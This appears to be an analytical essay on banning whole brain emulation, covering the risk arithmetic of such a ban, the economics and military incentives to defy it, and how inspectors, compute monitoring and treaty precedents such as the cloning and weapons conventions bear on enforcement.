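All the inputs in the next table are illustrative. The table assumes that a ban halves the chance of emulation coming first (h = 50%) and that N is 20%. Most rows set E at 12%, from a 5% risk at the first step and about 7.4% at the second, which are assumptions that favor emulation. A p of 40% describes a close race, while a p of 2% is nearer to the present situation, in which non-human AI is far ahead.

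| p | E | d, in percentage points | Change in total risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12% | 0 | +1.6 |
| 40% | 12% | −0.1 | +1.52 |
| 2% | 12% | 0 | +0.08 |
| 2% | 12% | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| 2% | 12% | +0.1 | +0.18 |
| 2% | 25% | 0 | −0.05 |

In a close race, a ban that blocked the safer order would do serious harm, and d would have to be about −2 points to offset it. When p is 2%, the same ban adds only 0.08 points to the total risk, and a d of −0.1 points is enough to make the ban lower the risk instead. This is because the gap between N and E matters only in the 1% of cases where the ban changes the order, while d applies in the other 99%. Even someone who is certain that emulated people would be much safer than AI should therefore want to know how a ban affects AI development.

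At McAleese's guess of one percentage point per year, a ban that changed N only by giving safety researchers more time would have to delay AI by about five weeks to produce a d of −0.1. The memo estimates that $100 million of spending on emulation research brings AI forward by about a day, and by four days at most. At these rates, a ban would have to prevent between $0.9 billion and $4.6 billion of spending to delay AI by five weeks, while the memo puts current spending in the low tens of millions a year. These estimates suggest that d is closer to zero than −0.1, though researchers who moved to AI companies could push it above zero, and one important discovery about the brain could make the average misleading.

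With p at 2% and d close to zero, the result is a few hundredths of a percentage point, up or down. Nobody knows N or E to within several points, so we can't tell from this calculation whether a ban would make the world safer or more dangerous. The effect is probably small, though, unless emulation has a realistic chance of coming first. Even a perfectly enforced ban (h = 100%) would add only 0.16 points.

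### Effects outside the formula

The formula treats E as fixed, but a ban could change it. The remaining developers might work in secret, with weaker oversight and faster computers, and choose people to copy for their loyalty. This would add p × (1 − h) × the change in E to the total risk. If a badly enforced ban raised E by 10 points, the risk in the close race would rise by another 2 points, more than the 1.6 points from changing the order. With p at 2%, the addition would be 0.1 points.

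E also has to be based on the emulations that people would actually make first. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom wrote that a cruder emulation, with a distorted human-like mind, would probably come before a faithful one. An estimate of E that assumes well-chosen, faithful copies would therefore be too low.

The chances and the risks are also linked. Emulation is most likely to come first if AI development stalls or governments halt it. People would then have had decades to study AI safety, so N might be well below 20% and the advantage of emulation smaller. But if a halt looked likely to collapse, help from emulated researchers would be more valuable.

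Some histories don't fit either order. In the AI pause that some supporters of uploading want, an early form of AGI might help people create emulations before anyone built a superintelligence. The memo describes this as the best case for emulation research and gives it a chance of about 1%, counting only worlds where emulations would also be useful. Suppose emulation takes 12 months to develop once the pause begins, and the pause has a one in 12 chance of collapsing each month. The pause would then last long enough about 35% of the time.

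A ban before AGI would mean starting with less knowledge. The memo estimates that ten years of work by the whole field would save only about two months after AGI, because advanced AI could redo most of it quickly. If governments lifted the ban when the pause began, emulation would take 14 months instead of 12, and the chance of finishing in time would fall from 37% to 31%. The memo assumes that success would lower the risk by 10 points in these worlds. Multiplying this by the 6-point fall and the probability of these worlds gives an increase of about 0.006 points in total risk. If governments kept the ban during the pause, the entire 37% chance of finishing would be lost, and the increase would be about 0.04 points.

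The formula counts only permanent catastrophes, so it leaves out the suffering of emulated workers and the lives of people who would have survived through uploading. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept a higher risk to get either technology sooner, since most of those people will otherwise die within the century. The delay could matter more to that person than the order of arrival.

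## Economic and national incentives to defy a ban

The fourth premise of the argument against a ban is that some companies and countries would break it because they had so much to gain. Their potential gain depends on how valuable emulated workers would be, which depends largely on what non-human AI can do by the time anyone can emulate a person.

### How copying lowers wages

In 1994 Hanson illustrated the economics with an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to lend her the money to copy herself. The copy would owe money for the computer she runs on, but she would already know contract law and could start earning at once. The original agrees if she expects the copy to find life worth living after the loan payments. As long as lawyers' wages stay above the lowest income she would accept, she has the same reason to make another copy, and each copy lowers wages slightly. Hanson thought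 a few people reasoning this way could push wages close to that minimum, and that a large share of all contract lawyers might then be copies of one woman.

Shulman expected wages in a fully competitive market to fall to the cost of computing. Companies would keep adding copies of emulated workers as long as the work earned more than the hardware cost to rent. Their demand would raise hardware prices and the extra workers would lower wages, until the workers earned just enough to pay for their own computers and bandwidth.

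Computer owners, lenders and shareholders would gain from this. Hanson expected total wealth to rise, so a biological lawyer with enough shares and property could stop working and still get richer. One who owned nothing except her training would lose her income.

In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a society of emulations, Hanson estimated that such an economy would double every month, growing about 4,000-fold in a year. The present world economy takes more than 20 years to double. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, quotes Hanson's two arguments for the estimate in a critical review on Econlib. The first starts from 3D printers that can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. The second compares the eras of foraging, farming and industry. The economy grew much faster in each era than in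 the one before, and another jump of similar size would give a doubling time between a week and a month.

Caplan finds both arguments very weak. A factory needs land, raw materials and permits, and a zoning dispute alone could delay one for much longer than a month. If emulations were bad at any essential task, everyone would have to wait for biological people to do it. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate. The comparison of eras is especially weak evidence because it extrapolates from only two earlier jumps.

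A reader of the review asked what the emulations would be doubling their output of each month, and why. Hanson replied that they would mostly produce what they need to exist, such as computers, energy and cooling. Much of the growth would therefore be more emulations and more machines to run them, and biological people would benefit mainly through their investments.

### What a company could earn

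Suppose a company breaks a ban and runs a million copies of one engineer. Each copy costs $2 an hour to run, works 2,000 hours a year and does work for which customers would otherwise pay a person $40 an hour. If the company keeps everything the copies earn, its yearly profit is

($40 − $2) × 2,000 hours × 1,000,000 copies = $76 billion.

Now suppose non-human AI can do the same work for $1 an hour. If AI companies compete for customers, the price of the work falls to about $1, and the company running the copies loses $1 for every hour they work. It would do better to shut them down and rent the AI. The table varies the competition and keeps everything else the same.

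| Who else can do the work | Price of an hour's work | Profit per copy per hour | Yearly profit from a million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only biological people | $40 | $38 | $76 billion |
| Many rival companies with emulations | About $2 | About zero | About zero |
| Non-human AI at $3 an hour | $3 | $1 | $2 billion |
| Non-human AI at $1 an hour | $1 | −$1 | −$2 billion |

The second row shows Hanson's and Shulman's prediction for a world without a ban, where rivals copy engineers until the profit disappears. If a ban kept most of those rivals out, the one company that disobeyed could keep charging $40. Without capable AI, a ban that nearly everyone obeyed would therefore make cheating very profitable, which supports the fourth premise.

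The company would also have to recover the cost of scanning the engineer's brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* budgets $100 billion for a human wiring map, based on its projected 2030 price of about $1 per neuron. A company earning $76 billion a year could pay that back in 16 months. At $2 billion a year, it would need 50 years, and few investors would wait that long for an illegal business.

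A cost of $2 an hour is also far below anything possible today. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimated that one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour on current chips, and that the same chips could run at least 1,250 copies of a frontier AI model. Cheaper chips would reduce both costs in proportion, so by the time an emulation cost $2 an hour, a copy of that model would cost less than a fifth of a cent an hour. An hour of a model's work isn't necessarily worth an hour of an engineer's, and chips designed for emulation could narrow the cost gap. Even so, the assumed price of $1 for AI probably makes emulation look more competitive than it would be.

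Hanson wrote in 1994 that the era of uploads might end once human-level AI became available at competitive hardware costs. If such AI arrives before uploads, that era may never begin. Companies would then have a profit motive to develop uploads only for work that AI still did badly or that governments had forbidden AI to do.

### Customers who want to survive

Cheap AI labour would not satisfy people who want uploading so that they can outlive their bodies. Nobody can sell them uploading yet, but some already pay to have their brains preserved in the hope that it will become possible. In 2018 the start-up Nectome tested demand by offering places on a waiting list for a refundable $10,000 deposit, as MIT Technology Review reported in *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is "100 percent fatal"*.

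Nectome put its preservation service on sale in spring 2026, as Harms describes in *Nectome*. It charges $250,000 per person, though early customers could pay as little as $20,000 until the end of April. Harms, an AI safety researcher and longtime enthusiast for brain preservation, bought two places. The company had practised on pigs and donated bodies but had not yet preserved a client.

Very few people have chosen preservation so far. The two largest older organisations, Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, have each preserved about 250 people in some 50 years, and Harms estimates that fewer than 50 people a year are now preserved worldwide. A proven upload would attract many more customers than unproven storage does. Harms guesses that about 500,000 people who could afford Nectome's price die each year in circumstances that would suit its procedure. If one in a thousand of them chose preservation,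 Nectome would have 500 clients and $125 million in revenue a year.

Scanning costs matter much more to a business that sells survival than to one that sells labour. An employer could scan one good engineer and copy her a million times, but a company selling survival would have to scan every customer. At $1 per neuron, each scan would cost $86 billion. The price would have to fall by a factor of about 340,000 before a customer with $250,000 could afford it. Until the price fell a long way, demand for survival could not finance much defiance of a ban, except perhaps by one of the richest people in the world.

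Customers might not need to break the law at home either. Nectome's procedure relies on medically assisted dying, and customers from places that forbid it can travel to Oregon, which accepts non-residents. Nectome has considered storing bodies in Canada, Sweden or Norway, and Harms thinks moving them across borders is not very hard legally. Nectome also plans to ask customers whether they would accept uploading if biological revival were impossible, and which countries, if any, their remains should never enter. If a customer has left such instructions, her brain can be stored for a century until a ban ends, or her trustees can send it to a country that never had a ban.

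That makes the wish to survive a weak reason to run a secret laboratory but a good reason to look for a permissive country. Such a country could attract wealthy patients, much as Oregon attracts people seeking an assisted death. Medicine might reduce demand, since people who expect doctors to cure their illnesses have less need for uploading, but it can't remove the risk of a fatal accident.

### Human company and medical research

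Some customers might still want a human mind even if AI were cheaper. A bereaved man, for example, might prefer a counsellor who has lost her own husband. But living counsellors can offer that legally, so a company that broke the ban could compete only on price, and would probably have to pass its emulations off as living people. Clients who cared enough to pay extra for a human might be furious if they found out. Companies would have the strongest incentive to break the ban when customers want a particular person who has died or has no time for them, such as a famous teacher, but that market is probably much smaller than the market for ordinary labour.

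Medical research gives companies and universities a reason to want emulation, but a weaker reason to defy a ban on it. A drug company that tested treatments on emulated brains would need regulators to accept the results, and evidence from an illegal experiment would be hard to submit or publish. The company would gain more by asking for a research exemption, which politicians might grant if the emulation couldn't suffer.

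### What a country could gain from a lead

A government might want emulations even when no company could profit from selling their work. Competition can reduce profits to nothing while output keeps growing, and a country can tax that output or use it to build weapons.

Shulman argued that if an economy with emulations doubled every few weeks, a single nation could gain dominant economic and military power while others banned the technology. The others might then drop their bans to avoid falling behind. Suppose the nation that defies the ban starts with a tenth of the world economy. If its economy doubled every month, as Hanson projects, and other economies hardly grew, it would match all other countries combined in a little over three months. If emulations only raised its growth rate from 3% to 6% a year, an increase that would already amaze Caplan, and other countries kept growing at 3%,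 it would need more than 75 years. The economic case for defying a ban therefore depends mostly on a growth rate that nobody has been able to test.

The speed of emulations could help an army even before the economy had grown. Emulated officers who thought 1,000 times faster than their opponents would have almost three years to plan for every day that passed. They could draft an invasion plan, have colleagues criticize it and redraft it before a human staff had finished its first meeting. They would still have to wait for satellite images and for troops to move, so much of the extra time would be useless once fighting began. Today's chips would also limit them to about five times human speed. Non-human AI can also produce plans quickly, and a ban on emulation would not stop an army from using it.

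In 1994, Hanson saw no clear military implications of uploading, apart from the dangers of any sudden change. A soldier with a recent backup would not need to fear death, and her commander would lose her body but keep her skills. He regarded this as another case of labour becoming cheaper, which gives little indication of whether attackers or defenders would benefit.

### An army of one person's copies

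Shulman thought the change would be greater if the copies formed superorganisms, whose members accept deletion for the good of the group. He estimated that a government might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour by starting a copy of a well-rested analyst for each one and deleting it afterwards. He expected some people to accept deletion because they believe they survive in their other copies or because they care more about a cause than about themselves.

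Rulers could also copy one loyal officer many times, test the copies, and regularly replace them from the same saved file before their views changed. Shulman imagined an army, a civil service and a police force staffed with such copies, with one for each of the other residents if the rulers wanted to watch everybody. He noted that such a force could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent tyranny.

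He also imagined a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. Ordinary citizens would regard that as a catastrophe, but copies who considered deletion routine might accept it, because the survivors could build new hardware and restore the dead from saved files. The example works only if emulations make up nearly all of the population and control the government, since biological citizens could not be restored.

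Loyal copies could give a government subordinates it trusts, which AI progress might not provide. A government might have AI that plans better than any general and still refuse to give it command of weapons, because nobody knows what it would do with them. Copies of an officer whom her superiors had known for 20 years could look safer. But she was loyal as an ordinary subordinate, and a million copies of her would have far more power than she ever had. Because the copies would be so alike, whatever turned one against the government might turn them all.

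### What governments are paying for

Several governments fund large brain-mapping programmes, but none of the main ones in China or the United States states emulation as its aim. The International Consortium for Primate Brain Mapping, which China leads, began work on 20 September 2025 and plans to study the brains of marmosets, macaques and people. Its chair, Mu-ming Poo, described its goal as understanding the neural architecture behind all the brain's functions, according to *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate and human brains in great detail* (2025).

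*China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains*, an article in Science, reported that the primate brain-mapping consortium started with nine institutions from seven countries, including Germany, India and South Korea. Tensions with China had kept American institutions out, although individual American scientists took part. Shanghai and the central government had pledged money but were still negotiating how much. They would also support a central hub to image tissue at resolutions finer than a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre), though this might still be too coarse to trace the thinnest nerve fibres.

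Other Chinese projects have medical aims. A collaboration of more than 30 institutions mapped parts of rodent and primate brains in 2025 and presented the work as a step towards a precise map of the human brain, as Zhou (2025) reported in *Breakthrough could aid brain disease diagnosis, treatment*. *The China Brain Multi-omics Atlas Project (CBMAP)* (2026) describes another project, which will measure genes, proteins and other molecules in more than 1,000 human brains to study ageing and mental illness.

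In the United States, NIH, the government's medical research agency, runs the BRAIN CONNECTS programme to develop ways to map brain connections in animals from mice to humans. NIH hopes the maps will explain how brain circuits work and help doctors treat disease. The Transmitter reported in *BRAIN Initiative researchers dream big amid shifts in leadership, funding* that the larger BRAIN Initiative had asked about 100 researchers to "dream big" about its next ten years, but one scientist doubted the value of this when the next year's funding was uncertain. A government preparing to race for emulation would probably not leave its main brain programme with such uncertain funding.

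Official interest in mind uploading could grow quickly once a useful product existed, as it has for brain implants. *Government strategy is shaping the global brain-computer interface race* (Platt, 2026) reports that China approved an implant for paralysed patients in March 2026 and gave it a health insurance billing code within 48 hours. Platt also describes a 2025 European Commission report that discusses neurotechnology in areas from consumer protection to defence. Implants connect a living brain to a computer without copying it, so these policies aren't evidence of a plan to emulate people.

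The mapping programmes still matter because a government that later changed its mind about a ban would already have microscopes, stored human tissue and people trained to use both. It would lack a working model of how neurons behave, and would have to recruit modellers from the very small field of emulation research.

### Why a government might comply

Large benefits don't always persuade governments to develop a technology. Nearly all have joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, and dozens forbid human reproductive cloning, though both technologies had supporters who promised power or profit. Politicians would have several reasons to restrict emulation too. Voters would fear for their wages, and the gains would go first to people who owned computers and shares. Caplan observes that even countries with friendly regulators obstruct technologies that threaten those in power. Few technologies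 could threaten them more than a large population of fast, clever emulations.

Caplan also shows how great that threat would be on Hanson's own assumption that emulations would live through thousands of years in one calendar year. If each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing biological people's property, the chance of a seizure within that year would be around 40%. Caplan doesn't expect this, because he thinks employers would copy the most docile and hard-working people they could find. But a government would have to be very confident of that before it broke a treaty to create emulations.

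As long as a ban leaves non-human AI legal, a government also loses little by complying. With $100 billion and a limited supply of chips, it could expand an existing AI industry or begin a brain-mapping project that might produce its first useful worker decades later. This is the main weakness of the fourth premise at present. Governments would have much more reason to defy the ban if they had also restricted AI, or if they wanted human loyalty enough to spend heavily on it.

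Fear of a rival could still push a government into a secret programme it would prefer not to have. Shulman suggested that countries with emulations could reassure one another through joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side. After each visit the inspectors would return to an earlier saved state, so they could not take military secrets home. But this method requires emulations, so it could not enforce a ban on creating the first ones.

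Some scientists would support an agreement. *China AI Brain Research*, a study from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found almost unanimous agreement among Chinese scientists that the safety of future AI requires international agreements. A government that wants emulations for growth or loyal soldiers has a reason to cheat whatever its rivals do. A government that only fears falling behind would probably comply if it could see that its rivals were complying too. By the study's account, the United States was poorly prepared to check, because it had no national organisation for tracking foreign science and technology and its existing efforts to monitor China were fragmentary.

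## Whether a ban could be enforced

A government that would obey a ban on emulation only if its rivals did needs a way to check on them. The evidence it could find depends on the project's stage, because preserving a brain, scanning it, building a model and running the model each leave different traces.

### What an inspector could see at each stage

| Stage | Visible signs | Lawful work with similar signs |
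|---|---|---|
| Preserving brains | Storage tanks, clients, contracts | Brain banks, cryonics |
| Scanning | Microscopes, stained tissue, many technicians | Pathology, maps of animal brains |
| Storing and tracing the images | Very large orders for storage, heavy computing | Cloud services, astronomy, medical imaging |
| Building the model | Research papers, software, job advertisements | Computational neuroscience |
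| Running a human emulation | Thousands of chips, their electricity and heat | Large AI models, weather forecasting |
| Selling an emulated person's work | Customers and payments | Any AI service |

If laboratories used electron microscopes, scanning a human brain would be very hard to hide. The Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse brain would take 20 microscopes about five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has about 1,229 times as many neurons, so at the same rate per neuron it would take about 123,000 microscope-years, or more than 12,000 microscopes running for a decade. Manufacturers would notice orders that large, and export officials could ask manufacturers about them.

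Expansion microscopy makes this sign less reliable, because it works with light microscopes, which hospitals and universities already own in large numbers. But tissue that swells to 20 times its length in every direction takes up 8,000 times as much space. A mouse brain would become about four litres of gel and a human brain about ten cubic metres. Technicians would have to slice, stain and photograph all of it, so a visiting inspector would see an operation more like a factory than a laboratory.

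Model-building leaves the fewest physical signs because it takes scientists, software and fairly ordinary computers. An inspector would therefore learn more from talking to the staff than from looking at the equipment. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, which makes this approach more practical.

### The size of a human scan

The images of a brain also take up a lot of room. According to Asimov Press, Wellcome expected the images of a mouse brain to fill about 500 petabytes. Scaling that by the number of neurons gives, for a human brain,

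500 petabytes × (86 billion ÷ 70 million) ≈ 614,000 petabytes,

or about 600 exabytes. An exabyte is a million terabytes, so the images would fill some 20 million hard drives of 30 terabytes each. The true figure is probably higher, because the amount of data depends on the volume of tissue, and neurons are more thinly spread in a human brain than in a mouse brain. The 2 to 2.8 zettabytes mentioned earlier, an estimate for images at 10 nanometres, is three to five times as much.

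Compressing the files by a factor of 128, the best figure so far, would reduce 600 exabytes to about 5, which would fit on 160,000 drives. A large cloud company could store that much without outsiders noticing, but an ordinary research institute could not.

Newer microscopy could either reduce or increase the storage a scan needs. Images at 20 nanometres instead of 10 would need only an eighth of the storage, because resolution is halved in all three dimensions. But each extra colour adds another full set of images, so staining the tissue for a dozen proteins would add more data than the lower resolution saved.

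Storage is also a temporary sign, because a project needs the raw images only until software has traced them, and the finished model is tiny by comparison. The memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates that one emulation would run on about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, needed mostly for their memory. At 80 gigabytes per chip, the model would take up at most about 1.6 petabytes, which fits on 54 drives in a single cabinet. Inspectors therefore have their best chance of finding a project while it is still scanning. Once somebody has a working model, its storage would be very hard to detect, and inspectors would have to look for the computers that run it.

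### Finding the computers and identifying the program

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with the computing capacity of as few as about 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about data centres below 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They are writing about AI, but emulations would run on the same chips. An emulation that needed 20,000 H100s would be at about twice the 10,000-chip level, but that margin would disappear if better software halved the requirement.

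If AI remained legal, inspectors who found the building would still have to determine what its chips were doing. By the memo's forecast for the end of 2027, 20,000 chips would be about 0.02% of the world's supply, and thousands of other clusters would be at least as large. Chips running a brain model have to exchange results at every step, which produces a regular rhythm in the network traffic, but weather models produce a similar rhythm. To tell them apart, an inspector would probably need to see the code, or rerun part of the declared work and compare the results.

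Unlike a centrifuge or a missile, an emulated person could also tell an inspector what she was. Her owner might not let her speak to inspectors, and a large model could produce the same claim. Still, a treaty could give inspectors the right to interview any program that claimed to be a person, and they could ask about details of the original person's life that only she and her family knew.

### Equipment that doctors and biologists need

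Most of the equipment in the table has a medical use, so owning it is weak evidence of a violation. Suppose 2,000 laboratories own suitable microscopes, and two of them are preparing an illegal human emulation. An inspection that correctly flagged 90% of violators and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would produce about 2 correct accusations and 100 false ones. These numbers are invented, but when violations are rare, most accusations will be false even with a good test. Neuroscientists would soon resent the inspections, and their patients would complain to politicians.

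The amount of human tissue a project scans is a better indicator of uploading work than the kind of microscope it uses. The largest piece of human brain mapped at synapse level is a cubic millimetre. A law could set the limit at one cubic centimetre from any one person, which is 1,000 times that record but less than a thousandth of a brain. Hardly any current medical research would come near this limit, and inspectors could check compliance using tissue records and image files.

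Such a rule would be enforceable largely because it restricts so little. Researchers could still emulate worms, flies and eventually mice, and would learn most of what they need to emulate a human. A rule strict enough to slow that work would have to cover animal tissue, and inspectors would again have to monitor the 2,000 laboratories.

Medical exemptions could also become harder to refuse. If a whole human model ever predicted which drug would help a severely depressed patient, doctors would ask for permission to build more such models.

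### Digital twins and the missing line

Medical researchers already make personalised models of living patients' brains. *Principles and Operation of Virtual Brain Twins* (2026) defines a virtual brain twin as a personalised digital replica of an individual's brain, which would describe an upload equally well. Actual twins are much simpler. As EBRAINS's *Personalised Virtual Brain Twins* explains, software first divides a brain scan into regions and finds the bundles of fibres between them. Each region then gets an equation for the average activity of large groups of neurons, and researchers adjust the equations until the model matches recordings of the patient's brain. The resulting twin does not represent individual neurons or contain any of the patient's memories.

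Some newer twins are more detailed. *Digital Twin Brain simulation and manipulation of a functional brain network* (2026), a preprint on mental illness, combines a person's anatomy and brain activity in a model at "neuronal scale", so that researchers can test interventions on it. Ruohan Zhang, who led a review described in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, expects progress to come from combining imperfect sources: electron microscopy of small areas, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and an MRI scan of the whole brain. The review also describes future twins that would keep updating as the person learns and ages. A twin could therefore gradually become more like an emulation, with no single improvement turning it into one.

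A court would need a numerical threshold to enforce a ban, and scientists have not agreed on one. The scientific definition of emulation doesn't supply one, because it leaves open how much biological detail a model has to reproduce. If a researcher models the brain at the level of whole regions, an accurate medical twin might qualify. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a minimum standard for emulation, but they treat a model's faithfulness as a separate matter of degree and say the field has no standard way to measure it.

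Schuett (2023) addressed a similar problem with AI in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*. He argued that a legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, be understandable, survive technical change, and let people tell precisely and easily whether a case falls under it. He found existing definitions of AI far too broad and vague, and recommended that lawmakers regulate the particular techniques, uses and capabilities that create the risk.

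His advice suggests at least three possible rules for emulation. A rule about use could forbid selling the labour of a copied person, but it would apply only after someone had made the copy. A rule about capability could forbid any model that remembers its original's life. That comes closest to what people fear, but nobody can test for such memories until the model runs, and by then a violator could have copied the model. A rule about technique could forbid scanning a whole human brain at synapse level. It does best on precision and effort, since inspectors could count tissue samples and images without settling whether anything was conscious.

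This last rule would also separate today's medical twins from emulations fairly cleanly. Doctors make twins of living patients, and a synapse-level scan destroys the brain, so no patient's twin could include one. The separation would fail if statistical methods became good enough to fill in a person's memories from coarser scans. Current twins give no sign that this is close, and a coarse scan may not contain the information. The lack of a clear line between twins and emulations is therefore a smaller problem for a law about scanning than for one about models.

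### Cloning, gene editing and biological weapons

Governments have had mixed results restricting other technologies that involve life or copies of people. The most similar case is human reproductive cloning. In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a treaty against it, and almost no government wanted to defend the practice. The negotiations failed because countries could not agree whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Many countries have their own laws against reproductive cloning, though the United States has no federal one.

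No birth of a cloned human has been confirmed. The company Clonaid announced one in December 2002 but never produced any evidence. Scientists in China cloned two macaque monkeys in 2018, so technical difficulty alone may not explain the absence of human clones. But few people want a clone, who would be a baby with a mind of her own, take 20 years to grow up and owe her makers nothing, whereas an emulated engineer could start work at once. The cloning treaty negotiations may be a better guide to emulation than this absence, because governments might agree just as easily that nobody should run a copied person, and then fail to agree about brain mapping.

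Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit. Dozens of countries prohibit it, and Chinese guidelines began prohibiting it in 2003. In November 2018, the scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Most scientists condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later wrote the prohibition into its criminal law.

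His case shows the weakness of rules without inspection. Regulators acted only after the girls had been born, and the public learned of them because He wanted recognition and journalists were already looking into his work. The punishment may have deterred others, since nobody is known to have repeated the experiment outside his project. He needed only a small team and the equipment of a fertility clinic, whereas scanning a human brain would take an industrial operation that is much easier to detect. But emulations, unlike the three children his violation produced, could be copied, so a single successful violation of an emulation ban could produce as many people as there were chips to run them.

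The ban on biological weapons shows how a determined state can evade a prohibition. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop or stockpile germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The test is purpose because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. The treaty created no body to inspect countries, and a draft inspection system collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected it.

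The Soviet Union helped to draw up the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. So even a large project can stay hidden if the state protects it and inspectors have no right to enter. Most other governments seem to have kept the treaty, perhaps because germs are unreliable weapons that can infect the side that uses them. Emulations might offer steady benefits in peacetime, so governments could have less reason of their own to obey a ban on them, and the ban would need better inspection.

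The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, has a more encouraging record. Scher and colleagues note that its members have declared 97 production facilities and that inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. Members can also demand inspections of undeclared sites in other member states. A treaty banning emulation could copy both provisions, but it would first have to define the forbidden facilities clearly enough for inspectors to identify them.

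### Goertzel and Pitt's doubts about government control

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought governments were very unlikely to ban AGI. They were not neutral, since they were building an open-source AGI and recommended developing it sooner. Their argument depends on what they call an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that useful human-level AI is coming soon.

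Before that moment, Goertzel and Pitt argued, a ban would have to restrict the search engines, trading programs and military planning systems that people already relied on. Officials could not separate harmless AI from steps towards AGI, because experts couldn't either. A workshop of about a dozen experts had tried to devise tests and reached no definite conclusion. After that moment, the benefits would be obvious, and some countries would press ahead while diplomats were still talking. Goertzel and Pitt thought a secret AGI project would be much harder to detect than a nuclear test, which other countries can detect from a distance. They also warned that a failed ban could be worse than none, because it might leave the work to governments that cared less about safety.

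Of the earlier doubts about enforcement, those about detection have held up least well. The leading AI systems now depend on data centres that are easy to see, and regulators can measure computing power without deciding what counts as intelligence. Detection could become difficult again if people learned to build capable systems with far fewer chips.

Goertzel and Pitt also struggled to think of any advanced economy that had held back a technology with four features: a vague definition, large benefits within a few years, uses across many industries, and dangers that were still speculative. They attributed the restrictions on nuclear power to its modest benefits, its confinement to one industry and its clear definition. AI has at least the first three features. Emulation has a vague definition and speculative dangers, but no industry depends on it and nobody expects to profit from a human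 emulation soon. By Goertzel and Pitt's reasoning, a ban on emulation today should be much easier to pass and keep than a ban on AI.

Aguirre (2025) replies to this kind of pessimism in *Keep the Future Human* by listing things that governments have agreed to limit, including nuclear technologies, weapons of mass destruction, space weapons, environmentally destructive processes and the bioengineering of humans. The list shows that restraint is possible, but some of the agreements have been only partly effective. Four countries outside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty now have nuclear weapons, and one of them, North Korea, had been a member. Scher and colleagues treat past treaties as evidence that governments can adopt such measures, but not as evidence that the measures will work.

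The most useful precedent for a ban on emulation may be the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These chemicals were profitable and widely used, in products such as refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The phase-out was helped by the fact that chemists could define each substance exactly and companies could switch to others. Legal non-human AI would similarly give employers an alternative to emulations. Critics of an emulation ban worry about this substitution, but it would also help make the ban easy to keep.

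### Banning emulation and advanced AI together

If mind uploading and non-human general intelligence were both banned, researchers and investors who left one field could not legally move to the other. They could still move to medical AI, robots or brain implants, but none of these is a general intelligence.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI so far above human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They worried that restricting only machine learning would encourage researchers to race ahead with some other method, so the draft forbids superintelligence "by any means". No government has adopted it.

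The draft has three main controls:

- **Training.** It prohibits any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs above 10²² need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Chips.** Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared facility. Inspectors would check what the chips are doing by reading power and network measurements, watching cameras and rerunning declared work.
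- **Research.** It restricts work that would make general AI more capable, or would let people train it with much less computing power. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

Aguirre also relies on controlling computing power. He wants developers to measure and report all the computation they use, and governments to set hard caps on the amount used to train and run a system, enforced partly through security features built into the chips. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

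Emulations would be easier to find under either proposal than under an emulation ban alone, because inspectors already checking every large cluster for forbidden AI could look for emulations during the same visits. There would also be fewer large unexplained programs, because most of the AI development that could conceal an emulation today would have stopped.

Restricting AI as well would make cheating on an uploading ban more tempting, because an illegal emulation would no longer have to compete with cheap AI. Scher and colleagues propose that members of an agreement respond to violations with sanctions first, and then with any other means they have of disrupting the project. That might stop a company, but trying it against a nuclear power would be much more dangerous.

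### Whether the AI rules would reach an emulation

Neither proposal mentions emulated people. The draft defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning", or that acts in the physical, social or digital world. An emulated person easily fits this definition. Scher and colleagues admit that the wording may be too broad, and by Schuett's standards it is, but a narrower definition might not cover emulations. Even under the broad definition, the central prohibition would not apply to one emulated accountant running at human speed, because she would not be a superintelligence, but it might apply to a million fast copies of her working together.

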